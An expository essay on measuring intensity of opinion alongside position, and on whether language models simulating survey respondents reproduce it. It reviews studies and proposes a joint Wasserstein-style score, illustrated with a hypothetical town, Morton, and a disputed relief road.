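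Next, everyone who gives an absolute answer gets a few follow-up cases that vary the amount of harm and its probability. For example, would they accept the road if it disturbed one grave instead of 200, or if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disturbing any? The type of benefit should vary too, because people who refuse money may accept a trade that saves lives or offers a symbolic concession. Each respondent could see a small random selection of cases, which would keep the survey short and make it feel less like haggling.

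The order of these questions affects the answers. In the experiment that varied the amount of harm, Baron and Leshner's participants accepted 36% of the cases when they judged them before stating their values, but 18% when they stated their values first. Neither order is obviously right, so researchers should either choose one and use it for every population they compare, or randomise the order and report the results for both. Questions about money should come near the end, because Tetlock and colleagues found that they affect later answers.

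When someone refuses an offer, the survey should record the refusal as an answer and ask why. Useful options include "it would be wrong at any price", "the offer is too small", "I don't believe the council would pay" and "this would lead to worse things later". Only the first clearly indicates an absolute commitment. The last is a prediction, and a quarter of the answers in the wheat experiment included a similar one. Respondents should also be able to say that they find the question offensive, and if they do, the survey should stop making offers.

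Finally, the researcher repeats the screening question a few weeks later, without the follow-up cases in between, because a single "never" might reflect a passing mood or a misreading. The gap should be short, because commitments can change. Across seven studies with 2,785 participants, *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* found that people held a value less sacred after seeing others use it for their own gain. If Morton's council spent a year advertising the road as a tribute to the town's ancestors and fewer people then answered "never", the researcher could learn little from the drop about whether the first survey had been accurate.

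Suppose 100 opponents of the road go through this procedure. Sixty say it should not be allowed under any circumstances. Twelve of them accept a payment in one of the follow-up cases, and another 8 refuse only because they distrust the council or think the offer is too low. That leaves 40, and 34 of those give the same answer a month later. The researcher should publish all three figures, 60, 40 and 34, along with how many of the 34 would accept a small risk of accidental damage.

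## Getting strength from the model, not just probability

Once researchers know how strongly Morton's residents hold their views, they need comparable information from the language model. A high probability on one answer shows that the model's response is predictable, not that the opinion it expresses is strong. For example, a model that puts 99% on "somewhat favour" is almost certain to give a mild opinion.

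If the model stands for the whole town, 99% on "somewhat favour" means nearly everybody mildly supports the road. If it stands for one resident, it means she would almost certainly choose that answer. In both cases, only the word "somewhat" shows how strongly the view is held.

In their 2023 tests, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. They took this as a sign that the model expressed only the dominant view of certain groups and missed the variety in people's opinions. The figure doesn't show strong support for Biden, since a country full of lukewarm supporters would also give him 99% approval.

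Researchers can also change a model's probabilities without changing how strongly the opinion is held, by adjusting the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. If a model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises "yes" to about 98%.

### Three ways to read a distribution

How concentrated a distribution looks also depends on how researchers get it from the model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model how often the coin landed heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's next-token probabilities were badly wrong, even though the prompt contained the right answer. When the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages, it came much closer.

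They then compared the same three methods on survey questions, including 100 from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about how likely people were to read particular books. The table shows the average share of probability that would have to move to match the human answers.

| Model | Next-token probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
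| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Next-token probabilities did worse than an even spread over the options, which uses no information and had an error of 0.363. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. Much of GPT-4's apparent conviction therefore came from the sharpness of its probabilities.

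Every model also described the distribution more accurately than it sampled from it, with 9% to 44% more error in 30 written answers than in stated percentages. Some of that gap is noise, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Still, Meister and colleagues sensibly suggest asking a model for percentages and using a separate sampler to draw the answers.

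Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) scored models on three surveys with OpinionQA's metric, written as a percentage. For the strongest model in each of five families, stated percentages averaged 80.1 and repeated sampling averaged 64.0, though the sampling used only five answers per question. When they trained a regression to predict the human percentages from the models', the scores rose to 85.1 and 84.6, so most of the difference between the methods disappeared.

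*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to American and German political surveys. It tested eight methods. Asking the model to state percentages matched groups of people best, while making it choose from a fixed list of answers predicted individuals best on most of the surveys. Letting the model reason before answering did not reliably help.

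They also reversed the options and changed their labels to see whether the model's answers stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 with next-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated percentages and 0.74 with the fixed list. If a model puts 99% on "yes" but switches to "no" when "no" is listed first, the 99% isn't evidence of a strong view.

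Anyone who wants to know how many people give each answer should probably ask the model for percentages. When the answer options are graded, the percentages also give some information about how strongly people hold their views, but only if the model uses the strong options about as often as people do.

### How often models choose the strongest answers

Models that answer one simulated person at a time seem to choose the strongest answers far less often than people do. In their October 2026 audit of simulated Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that people chose either end of a rating scale 27% of the time, while the median for 47 text-generating models was 3%. The models chose the midpoint 38% of the time, compared with 21% for people.

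Prompting doesn't easily fix this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an August audit of 37 models, found that neither an instruction to correct the bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap. Newer models may be slightly worse. In the October audit, models released after the first audit chose the ends of the scale 2% of the time, compared with 4% for older models, but the difference was within the noise. The researchers suggest that training assistants to give moderate answers could be responsible, though they did not test this. Both audits use the same survey of 263 people about their work, so models might behave differently on guns or abortion.

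These audits also provide real examples of predictable but mild answers. In them, 31 models answered up to 20 times for each of 30 employees. For the median model, the answers for one employee varied only about as much as a 90 to 10 split between two options. The models also rarely chose the strongest answers.

Models sometimes overuse a strong option, so stretching every simulated answer towards the ends of the scale would not solve the problem. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models' answers about reading a book were "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. The models had exaggerated a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. Showing the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced the error.

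Another approach is to let the simulated person answer in words. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) starts from the finding that models' numerical ratings vary too little. Its method compares a written answer with the wording of each point on the scale and assigns ratings by similarity. This gave more realistic ratings of how likely people were to buy a product, but measuring opposition to a road is rather different.

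Converting words to ratings can also introduce errors. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) warns that the conversion can be circular. Suppose a model writes that a Morton resident is "not happy about the road", and the same model then rates this as "somewhat oppose". If the model tends to tone views down, it can do so both in the description and in the rating.

### Asking for position and intensity together

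To learn which side cares more, a researcher could ask the model for the joint distribution of position and intensity. Models are fairly good at stating percentages, so this is an obvious thing to try. But Meister, Ahnert, Kambhatla and their colleagues all asked about one question at a time, so their results don't show whether this approach works.

A model may get both totals right but treat support and strength of feeling as unrelated. In Morton, 60% support the road and 40% say it matters a great deal to them. Multiplying these gives 24% who support it and care a great deal, but the true figure is zero. Estimating the other combinations the same way would put 48% of the town in the wrong group.

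The alternative is to simulate residents one by one, ask each for a position and how strongly they hold it, and count the combinations. The evidence suggests that this method makes the opposite error, connecting the answers too closely. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of people from three surveys and asked whether each person would believe various false claims and share them. Believing a claim and being willing to share it is a little like holding a position and being willing to act on it.

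| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

People often believe things they wouldn't bother to pass on, and sometimes share things they don't believe. The simulated people did either much less often. If the model made the same error about the road, it would portray Ashby's mild opponents as campaigners simply because they opposed it.

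The "overstating" in the title has a narrow meaning. Choi and colleagues found that attitudes and habits, such as trust in science, had too much influence on the simulated answers, while the people someone talks to had almost none. Everything in the profile together explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 86% in the simulated ones. They did not find that simulated people held their attitudes more strongly.

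*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found the same kind of error in a much larger study. It built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real people in 28 European countries, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The profile attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers. In the simulated answers, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the total variation in the real answers with a Gemini model, and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

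This matters for intensity because people with the same background can differ greatly in how much they care. Suppose the profile says that a resident's grandparents lie in the burial ground. A model might portray every such resident as a determined opponent, although some real residents with grandparents there never visit and would happily accept the bus shelter.

### Importance items and vote credits

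Simulated respondents could also rate how important an attitude is to them. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of how search results and AI-generated podcasts affect attitudes, asked people "How important is your attitude on this topic to you?" on a seven-point scale, and whether the attitude was connected to their core moral values. Researchers could easily give a model the same questions, but the studies of simulated respondents described above did not test this. The models' preference for the middle of the scale would probably affect these answers too, and if everyone in a simulated town chose 4 out of 7, researchers would learn little from the ratings.

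Vote credits might reduce that problem by making the simulated person choose between issues. The model would get a profile, a list of ten policies and 100 credits. A short program would check that the votes stayed within the budget.

This is only a possibility so far, and it could go wrong in obvious ways. A model could buy three votes on everything, which is equivalent to always choosing the midpoint. It could also spend the whole budget on whichever issue best fits the stereotype. And as with real people, a fixed budget would show which issues a simulated resident cares about most, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour.

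### Sorting value statements

A Q-sort uses a different kind of forced trade-off. People place statements into columns from lowest to highest priority, and each column has a fixed number of places. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave 140 statements about moral values to 35 people and 12 models. The top and bottom columns each held eight statements, and the middle one held 28. The people placed statements directly into columns, while the models ranked all 140 and a program filled the columns in that order.

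A Q-sort avoids the bunching that affects ordinary rating scales because nobody can put every value at the top. The researchers found three broad outlooks among the people, which they called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They then compared how the people and the models organised the statements. Results varied a lot between model families, and a good overall match could hide a poor match on particular kinds of values. Changing the wording of the prompt also noticeably changed the results.

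Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Some gave almost the same order every time, but Zheng and colleagues found that this consistency did not mean they closely matched people. It also doesn't show that a view is strongly held, since a model could put the same statement in the middle column every time.

A Q-sort measures priorities well but gives only limited information about intensity. Like a vote budget, it doesn't show how much a person cares overall. The order also doesn't show how far apart two statements are, or whether a person would refuse to trade one for the other. A sample of 35 people is enough to identify some common outlooks, but not to estimate how many people in a country share each one.

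### Exchange rates from many choices

A researcher can also infer strength from choices, without asking for a rating. In a common model of choice, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(U_A − U_B))),

where U is how much the person values each outcome and k is how consistently their choices follow those values. The probability rises with the difference in value, which is probably the best argument for treating a high probability as a strong preference. The trouble is that it also rises with k, and one choice can't separate the two.

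Suppose an opponent in Ashby values stopping the road at 0.9 and each new bus shelter at 0.3. If the council offers her one shelter to accept the road, she chooses to stop the road 65% of the time if k is 1, but 99.8% of the time if k is 10. If it offers three shelters, she values both outcomes equally and chooses each 50% of the time, whatever k is. So the number of shelters at which her choice switches gives an exchange rate between the road and shelters that doesn't depend on k.

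*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used this general approach with language models, fitting values to their choices between pairs of outcomes and calculating how much of one good they would trade for another. But a model's own exchange rates are not a town's. To learn about Morton, a researcher would have to ask the model to choose as particular residents would, vary the size of the offer, and compare the offers at which its choices changed with those at which real people's did. A choice that no offer changed would look like an absolute commitment.

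It could also just be a crude rule. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one experiment, the patients were aged 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and either were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared 30 runs of each model with the choices of 289 people.

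People generally favoured the younger patient over the lighter drinker, but sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. In another experiment, which used cases that divide people, models often did not trade off a patient's criminal record against having children to support, although people were willing to.

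These choices do not establish that the models hold absolute commitments to youth or sobriety, because the first experiment used only one age gap, 40 years. A model that always prefers a patient of 30 to one of 70 might still choose a light drinker of 31 over a heavy drinker of 30. Varying the gap would help distinguish a very high exchange rate between age and drinking from a refusal to trade one for the other. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because pooling 289 people can make the group look flexible even if each person follows a strict rule.

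The models also understated disagreement. Across 14 pairs of patients, people went against the majority 17% of the time. Eight of the models, each run 60 times, departed from their own usual choice 0.2% to 6% of the time. These models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones could do better.

Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. This helps measure intensity, because someone with only a slight preference may be content to leave the decision to chance. People flipped the coin fairly often, but the models rarely did, and they also rarely chose options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" when the researchers offered those instead. Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them flip the coin much more often. However, more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the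 person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

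## Building and checking a score that includes intensity

As of late 2026, no published benchmark seems to compare models with people on position and intensity together. But a few projects have done part of this, and it isn't hard to sketch a score that covers both position and intensity.

### The closest existing tests

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) probably came closest. The researchers treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a single point and measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real respondent to the nearest other real one. A result of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as a second sample of real people would.

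Kumagae and Kaneko used two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer independently at random from the human shares scored 1.16 on the first survey and 1.25 on the second. The program had an unfair advantage because it was given the human shares. But when Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' shares to match, the models still did worse than a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of answers. Their test could pick up intensity if some of the questions measured it, but all the questions have equal weight, so a single question about how much an issue matters would hardly affect the result.

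Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, did use intensity, but for a different purpose. They told Gemini 3 Flash where 6,022 German voters stood on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how important each voter considered each issue. They then asked it to recommend a party for each voter and compared its advice with a formula that adds up the distances between voter and party on each issue, weighted by the issue's importance. Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters, but it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% under the formula. This tests whether a model can use the intensities it is given, whereas a benchmark for representation would have to test whether it can estimate them.

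Other projects have discarded intensity. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scores a group's attitudes by the Wasserstein distance between distributions over only three labels (positive, neutral and negative). *ElectionSim* (2024), a simulation of American voters, started from ANES questions and removed distinctions such as "agree strongly" versus "agree somewhat", on the grounds that they were too demanding for the simulated voters. If simulated voters can't reproduce how strongly people agree, that seems like a good reason to keep measuring it.

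Some researchers have compared models with people on trade-offs. In *Generative AI voting* (2024), 1,703 people each divided 10 points among at least three of 33 local projects, and the researchers simulated 505 of these voters with six models. The points show how much a voter prefers one project to another. But voters could only support projects, so the data can't show which side of a dispute cares more. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang tested models on choices between home heating options. The best model averaged 77% accuracy, and Wang concluded that the models were not yet good enough for practical use.

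### The score in five steps

This score is an illustration that nobody has tested on real data. The Wasserstein distance, importance items, quadratic voting surveys and questions about absolute commitments are established tools. The combination is new, including the cost b and the separate figures for refusals.

1. Ask each respondent for both a position and an intensity, using the same instrument for everyone.
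2. Calculate the share of people at each combination. Two positions and three levels of intensity (mild, strong and absolute) make six combinations.
3. Get the model's share for each of the same six combinations.
4. Set a cost for moving probability between combinations: 1 for a change of position, plus b for each step of intensity.
5. Find the cheapest way to turn the model's distribution into the people's. Divide its cost by the highest possible cost and subtract the result from 1.

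The score is 1 − D/(1 + 2b), where D is the lowest total penalty. The divisor is the penalty for the worst error, which changes someone's position (1) and moves them two steps of intensity (2b). This first version puts absolute commitment at the top of the intensity scale. That keeps it simple, but absolute commitment isn't really a level of intensity, and the problems soon become obvious.

Suppose the people of Morton and a model have these distributions, with nobody at the "strong" level:

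| | Mild support | Absolute support | Mild opposition | Absolute opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Model | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Suppose b is 0.25. Moving 60% of the probability two steps, from absolute to mild support, adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the total. Moving the other 40% from mild to absolute opposition adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is 0.5 out of a possible 1.5, so the score is 0.667. If b is 0, errors in intensity don't lower the score, and the model scores 1.0, as it would on a yes-or-no question in OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA.

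Researchers could also score the graded questions they already have this way. With b at 0.25 and two levels of strength on each side, Model Q, which reversed the intensities, would score 0.92, and Model R, which put 40% of the town on the wrong side, would score 0.68. The scale also needs a position for people who take neither side, perhaps halfway between the mildest positions on each side.

### Choosing b

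The value of b sets how much an error in intensity counts compared with an error in position. Choosing it is a value judgement that more data can't settle. The table compares the model above with one that gets all the intensities right but counts 20% of the town as mild opponents when they are mild supporters.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right positions, reversed intensities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
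| Right intensities, 20% on the wrong side | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first model scores higher if b is below 0.1, and the second scores higher if it is above 0.1. Someone predicting the percentages in a yes-or-no poll should set b to zero. A council that wants to know whether the road will cause a dispute should set it much higher. Researchers should therefore publish results for several values of b, and choose those values before they see how the models do. Readers should compare scores only within each column, because the second model's score rises from left to right as the largest possible error increases, even though its own error stays the same.

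A sensible upper limit for b is 0.5. Above that, moving someone from mild to absolute counts for more than changing their side, so the smallest correction to the first model involves turning absolute supporters into absolute opponents. The model's score then starts to rise again, reaching 0.60 when b is 1. The limit depends on the number of levels. An importance item with five answers has four steps, so a b of 0.125 gives intensity the same total weight as a b of 0.25 with three levels.

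A more serious objection is that the penalty for changing sides is always 1. Mistaking a mild supporter for a mild opponent is penalized as much as mistaking an absolute supporter for an absolute opponent, though a mild supporter and a mild opponent would behave almost identically. The alternative is to place everyone on Cavaillé and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1 and measure the distance along it. If mild residents are at 0.1 or −0.1 and absolute ones at 0.9 or −0.9, the model with reversed intensities scores 0.56 and the model with 20% on the wrong side scores 0.98. Somebody predicting protests might prefer this version, but somebody who thinks a person's side matters in itself, however weakly they hold it, should keep the fixed penalty.

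### A separate line for refusals

When b is 0.25, mistaking a resident who refuses all trades for a mild opponent carries a penalty of 0.5, so a model can offset 40 such errors by putting 20 more mild residents on the right side. A council planning a compensation fund shouldn't accept that exchange.

It is better to take the refusers out of the score and report them separately, as shares of the whole town:

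| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who refuse any trade | 0% | 60% |
| Opponents who refuse any trade | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 60%, all mild supporters | 40%, all mild opponents |

The score then covers everyone else, with each group rescaled to 100%. Only the mild and strong levels remain, so the largest possible distance is 1.25. The remaining people are all supporters and the model's remaining residents are all opponents, so the distance is 1 and the score is 0.20.

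That is much lower than 0.667, and the low score reflects a serious mistake. A council relying on the model's distribution would set up the fund because it would expect every opponent of the road to consider an offer, but in the real town every opponent would turn the money down.

The score for everyone else can also be misleading. In this example, it compares 60% of the real town with 40% of the simulated one, so part of the difference comes from who was left out. Researchers should report the size of each remaining group beside the score. The human refusal figures should come from the full screening procedure.

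Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, provide evidence for reporting several numbers instead of one. They had models simulate the choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies. In their main comparisons, the simulated people's preferences had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's. Labelling the ends of the left-right scale in the prompt made the divide between left and right more realistic in all three countries, but the simulated people were still far too similar to one another, and in Chile they became even more so. A single combined score could have hidden this similarity.

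### Comparing the score with simpler predictions

A model can get a seemingly good score of 0.8 without any information about intensity. The table shows how some simple predictions for Morton would score with all three levels included and b at 0.25. All the predictions have the right 60 to 40 split.

| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Intensities reversed | 0.667 |
| Each side spread evenly over the three levels | 0.833 |
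| Everyone at the middle level | 0.833 |
| Right overall share at each level, but the same mix on both sides | 0.840 |

A model that scores 0.8 here would be worse than one that predicted the shares and guessed the intensities. To show this, researchers could build a baseline that keeps the model's positions but spreads its intensities evenly. They would then divide the model's distance by the baseline's distance and subtract the result from 1. The reversed model gets 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1, the prediction with the same mix on both sides gets 0.04, and a perfect model gets 1. A score of zero or below means the model's intensities were no better than an even spread. If the model has the right split between the two sides, the score is the same for any b above 0 and up to 0.5, so researchers would have much less reason to argue about which value to use.

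Models may find even simple baselines hard to beat. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested language models on 3,982 choices by Chileans. The models predicted between 53% and 61% of the choices, while a method that used only the general popularity of each policy predicted 67.9%. Larger models helped only a little in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the shares-only program on ANES and did worse than the better statistical methods. Still, the models in the Chilean test were fairly small open ones, and better models might beat the baseline there.

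The next check uses only human data. Researchers swap the intensities of supporters and opponents, then score the altered data against the original. In Morton, the score falls from 1 to 0.667. If it hardly falls on a real question, the two sides hold their views about equally strongly, and researchers can't use that question to test whether a model predicts which side cares more. A benchmark made up mostly of such questions would measure little more than the shares of supporters and opponents.

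A gentler version shuffles the intensities among all respondents. This leaves the totals for answers and intensities unchanged but breaks the link between each respondent's answer and its intensity, which lowers Morton's score to 0.84. The test would identify a measure that only appears to depend on that link. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that one existing measure of correlations between questions doesn't change when researchers shuffle the answers within each demographic group. They don't consider this a defect, because the measure describes how groups differ. However, it wouldn't distinguish Morton from Calder.

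It isn't clear how well models would reproduce the link itself. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that in earlier work, neither describing a respondent in the prompt nor training on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. But it also cites work in which models predicted associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well at the level of the whole population. That second result is a reason to ask models for the percentage at each combination as well as to simulate residents one at a time.

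### Checking the human data

A model could get a perfect score by reproducing a bad measure of intensity. Before using any human data as the standard, researchers should check that people with higher recorded intensity do more about the issue, as Cavaillé and colleagues did using donations and letters.

Evaluators can also check whether a model predicts stronger views in groups that have an obvious reason to care. When Cavaillé and colleagues asked about requiring equal pay for men and women using graded options, most people of both sexes strongly supported it, so the answers did little to distinguish women, who stood to gain, from men. Adding importance items helped somewhat, because women were more likely than men to be in the highest category. In the quadratic voting survey, the proportion of women rose steadily with the number of votes. The pattern was similar for paid parental leave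 among people who had just had a child or were planning to. A model that gave men and women the same intensity on equal pay would fail this check even if it predicted total support perfectly.

If researchers translate a model's words into levels, they also need to check the translation. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how one model turned words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" into numbers when carrying out instructions. It had no human data for comparison and describes this as the most pressing gap. Until someone fills that gap, it would be safer to have models choose from the same printed options as the respondents.

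The order of the options also affects the models' answers. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the positions of two policies in the prompt, the models changed 12% to 31% of their choices. A joint score should come from runs in both orders, with the difference between the two results reported beside it.

### Small groups and sampling error

Splitting people by both position and intensity leaves some very small groups. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey and 40 of them are opponents who would refuse any trade. The estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5.4%. If the survey includes 100 young renters and four of them are such opponents, the estimate for that group is also 4%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so a model that gave 8% could still be right. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that an estimate for people of a particular age, gender and religion may rest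 on far fewer respondents than one for gender alone.

An estimate of zero also needs an interval. If a sample includes 60 supporters and none of them refuses to trade, the true proportion of refusers among supporters could still be as high as about 5%, which could be hundreds of people in a large town.

Sampling error lowers even a perfect model's score. A model with exactly the right distribution would score about 0.96 on average against a random sample of 100 people from Morton, and about 0.99 against 1,000. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by comparing one half of the respondents with the other, but only if the group is large enough to split. Kumagae and Kaneko required at least 200 respondents in a demographic group before comparing them with each other, and only 203 of their 730 groups in the World Values Survey were large enough.

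### Gaming the score

The easiest way to inflate the score is to put everyone at the middle level of intensity. Each resident's predicted intensity is then at most one step from the truth, so with b at 0.25, a model with the right positions can't score below 0.833. Developers might do this unintentionally, because simulated people already tend to be too alike. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of simulating respondents and found that they kept only 24% and 23% of the real spread of opinion on average. Comparing a model with the even-spread baseline reveals the problem, because putting everyone in the middle gets exactly zero for Morton.

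Scoring people one at a time creates a different problem. Suppose 60% of a group are mild supporters, 40% are absolute supporters, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them. An accurate forecast for each person is 60% mild and 40% absolute. With b at 0.25, its average distance from the person's actual answer is 0.24. A forecast of 100% mild has an average distance of 0.20, so it scores better even though it leaves out the absolute supporters.

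A proper scoring rule solves this, because forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used one to grade forecasts of each employee's answers, and compared the scores with those of forecasts based on how often other employees gave each answer. Under one such rule, which adds up the squared errors over all the options, the honest forecast above would have an average error of 0.48 and the "everyone is mild" forecast 0.80. Researchers should therefore calculate the joint distance for whole groups, and use a proper scoring rule if they also want to grade predictions about individuals.

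Developers could also train on the published answers. Keeping some issues secret would help, especially issues where the less expected side cares more. Otherwise a model could learn a rule such as "opponents care more", which works in Morton but fails in Calder.

### Surveys that ask both questions

The biggest practical obstacle is the shortage of surveys that record position and intensity for the same people. Some do exist, and researchers could start with these:

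| Survey | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2025 | Position from 1 to 11 and personal importance from 1 to 5, for 7,337 people | Three issues |
| ANES, 2024 | Position and importance on abortion; position and strength on many other issues | Strength questions often produce bunching |
| Cavaillé and colleagues, 2018 | Ten policies, with importance items or vote credits for some respondents, plus behaviour | Eight years old |
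| *Generative AI voting* | Points given to 33 projects by 1,703 people | No way to oppose a project |

The German study is the best place to start, because it has thousands of respondents and asks about importance separately from position. Its positions run from 1 to 11, so a change in position should count as the number of points moved divided by 10, instead of a flat 1.

For the 2024 American survey, ANES (2026) lists a question about abortion policy followed by one about how important the issue is to the respondent. For the death penalty, voter identification, a border wall and many other issues, it lists a question about position followed by one about strength. The *2024 Household Questionnaire* (ANES, 2025), which went to respondents' spouses and partners, combines position and strength in a single question about regulating greenhouse emissions. People can favour or oppose regulation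 "a great deal", "a moderate amount" or "a little".

ANES also asked people whether they had joined a protest, signed a petition, given money or contacted a federal official. Most of these questions aren't about a particular issue, so the answers are a weaker check than donations to a group that campaigns on guns. Some of the 2024 respondents had also taken part in 2016 and 2020 (ANES, 2026). Where ANES repeated its questions, researchers could check whether people who called an issue important still did so years later.

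Ordinary polls might provide data on more issues. YouGov's *Issue Positions and Importance* (2024) asked 1,000 American adults to rate the importance of many issues, and 46% called abortion very important. To calculate a joint score from such a poll, a researcher would need each respondent's answers, not just the totals.

None of these surveys appears to include a question that would identify absolute commitments. The ANES household questionnaire has an abortion scale that ends at "always illegal with no exceptions", but someone could want that law and still bargain over it. Researchers could calculate the joint score from the German data now, but they would need to run a new survey to get the refusal figures.

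## Using intensity in training and in decisions

Suppose researchers ran the new survey in Morton and found that 60% of residents mildly supported the relief road and 40% absolutely opposed it, and a model reproduced these results exactly. The council would know how strongly its residents feel, but not whether the strong opposition of 40% should outweigh the mild support of 60%. Answering that requires a decision about whose preferences should count for more, however accurately the model describes intensity. Someone can want a model to describe intensity perfectly and still think that every resident should get one vote.

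Developers face the same decision when they train language models on people's preferences. The usual training methods already give intensity some weight, though rather haphazardly.

### The case for giving intensity weight

Suppose 60 residents of a town would each pay 50 dollars to have a road, and the other 40 would each pay 500 dollars to stop it. The road would win a majority vote. But if each opponent paid 100 dollars to cancel the road and the supporters split the money, each supporter would get about 67 dollars, and all 100 residents would be better off than with the road.

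In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue that one vote per person gives everyone an equal chance to influence the result but gives no extra weight to people with more at stake. A majority that barely cares can therefore do great harm to a minority. They say the traditional remedies, such as supermajorities and rights protected by judges, all "badly misfire", for example by causing gridlock or corruption. They propose using quadratic voting in real elections instead.

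The political scientist Robert Dahl raised the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), writing that "probably no one would advocate" majority rule for every situation. Dahl wanted a minority to prevail over a majority, but only if the minority really felt strongly and the majority really was indifferent. According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2022), he concluded that no realistic rule could do this, partly because intensity is hard to observe.

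### What a system loses by learning only from choices

Most AI assistants learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these picks, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The data usually don't include how much better the person thought the chosen response was.

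Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much people could lose as a result. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and average these over the population. The distortion of a training method is

(highest average utility of any option) / (average utility of what the method picks),

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best option. A distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

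If people always chose the option they preferred, the loss could be enormous, because their choices would reveal nothing about intensity. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people choose by the same logistic model as the Ashby opponent who weighed the road against bus shelters, with β in place of k for how consistently choices follow utility. Someone who slightly prefers one option will often pick the other, while someone who greatly prefers it almost never will. When a developer pools many people's choices, the totals therefore partly reflect intensity.

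The table shows two populations in which 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. The gaps are differences in utility multiplied by β.

| | Gap for people who prefer A | Gap for people who prefer B | Choices for A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1 | 3 | 46% | B ahead by 0.6 |
| Second population | 3 | 30 | 57% | B ahead by 10.2 |

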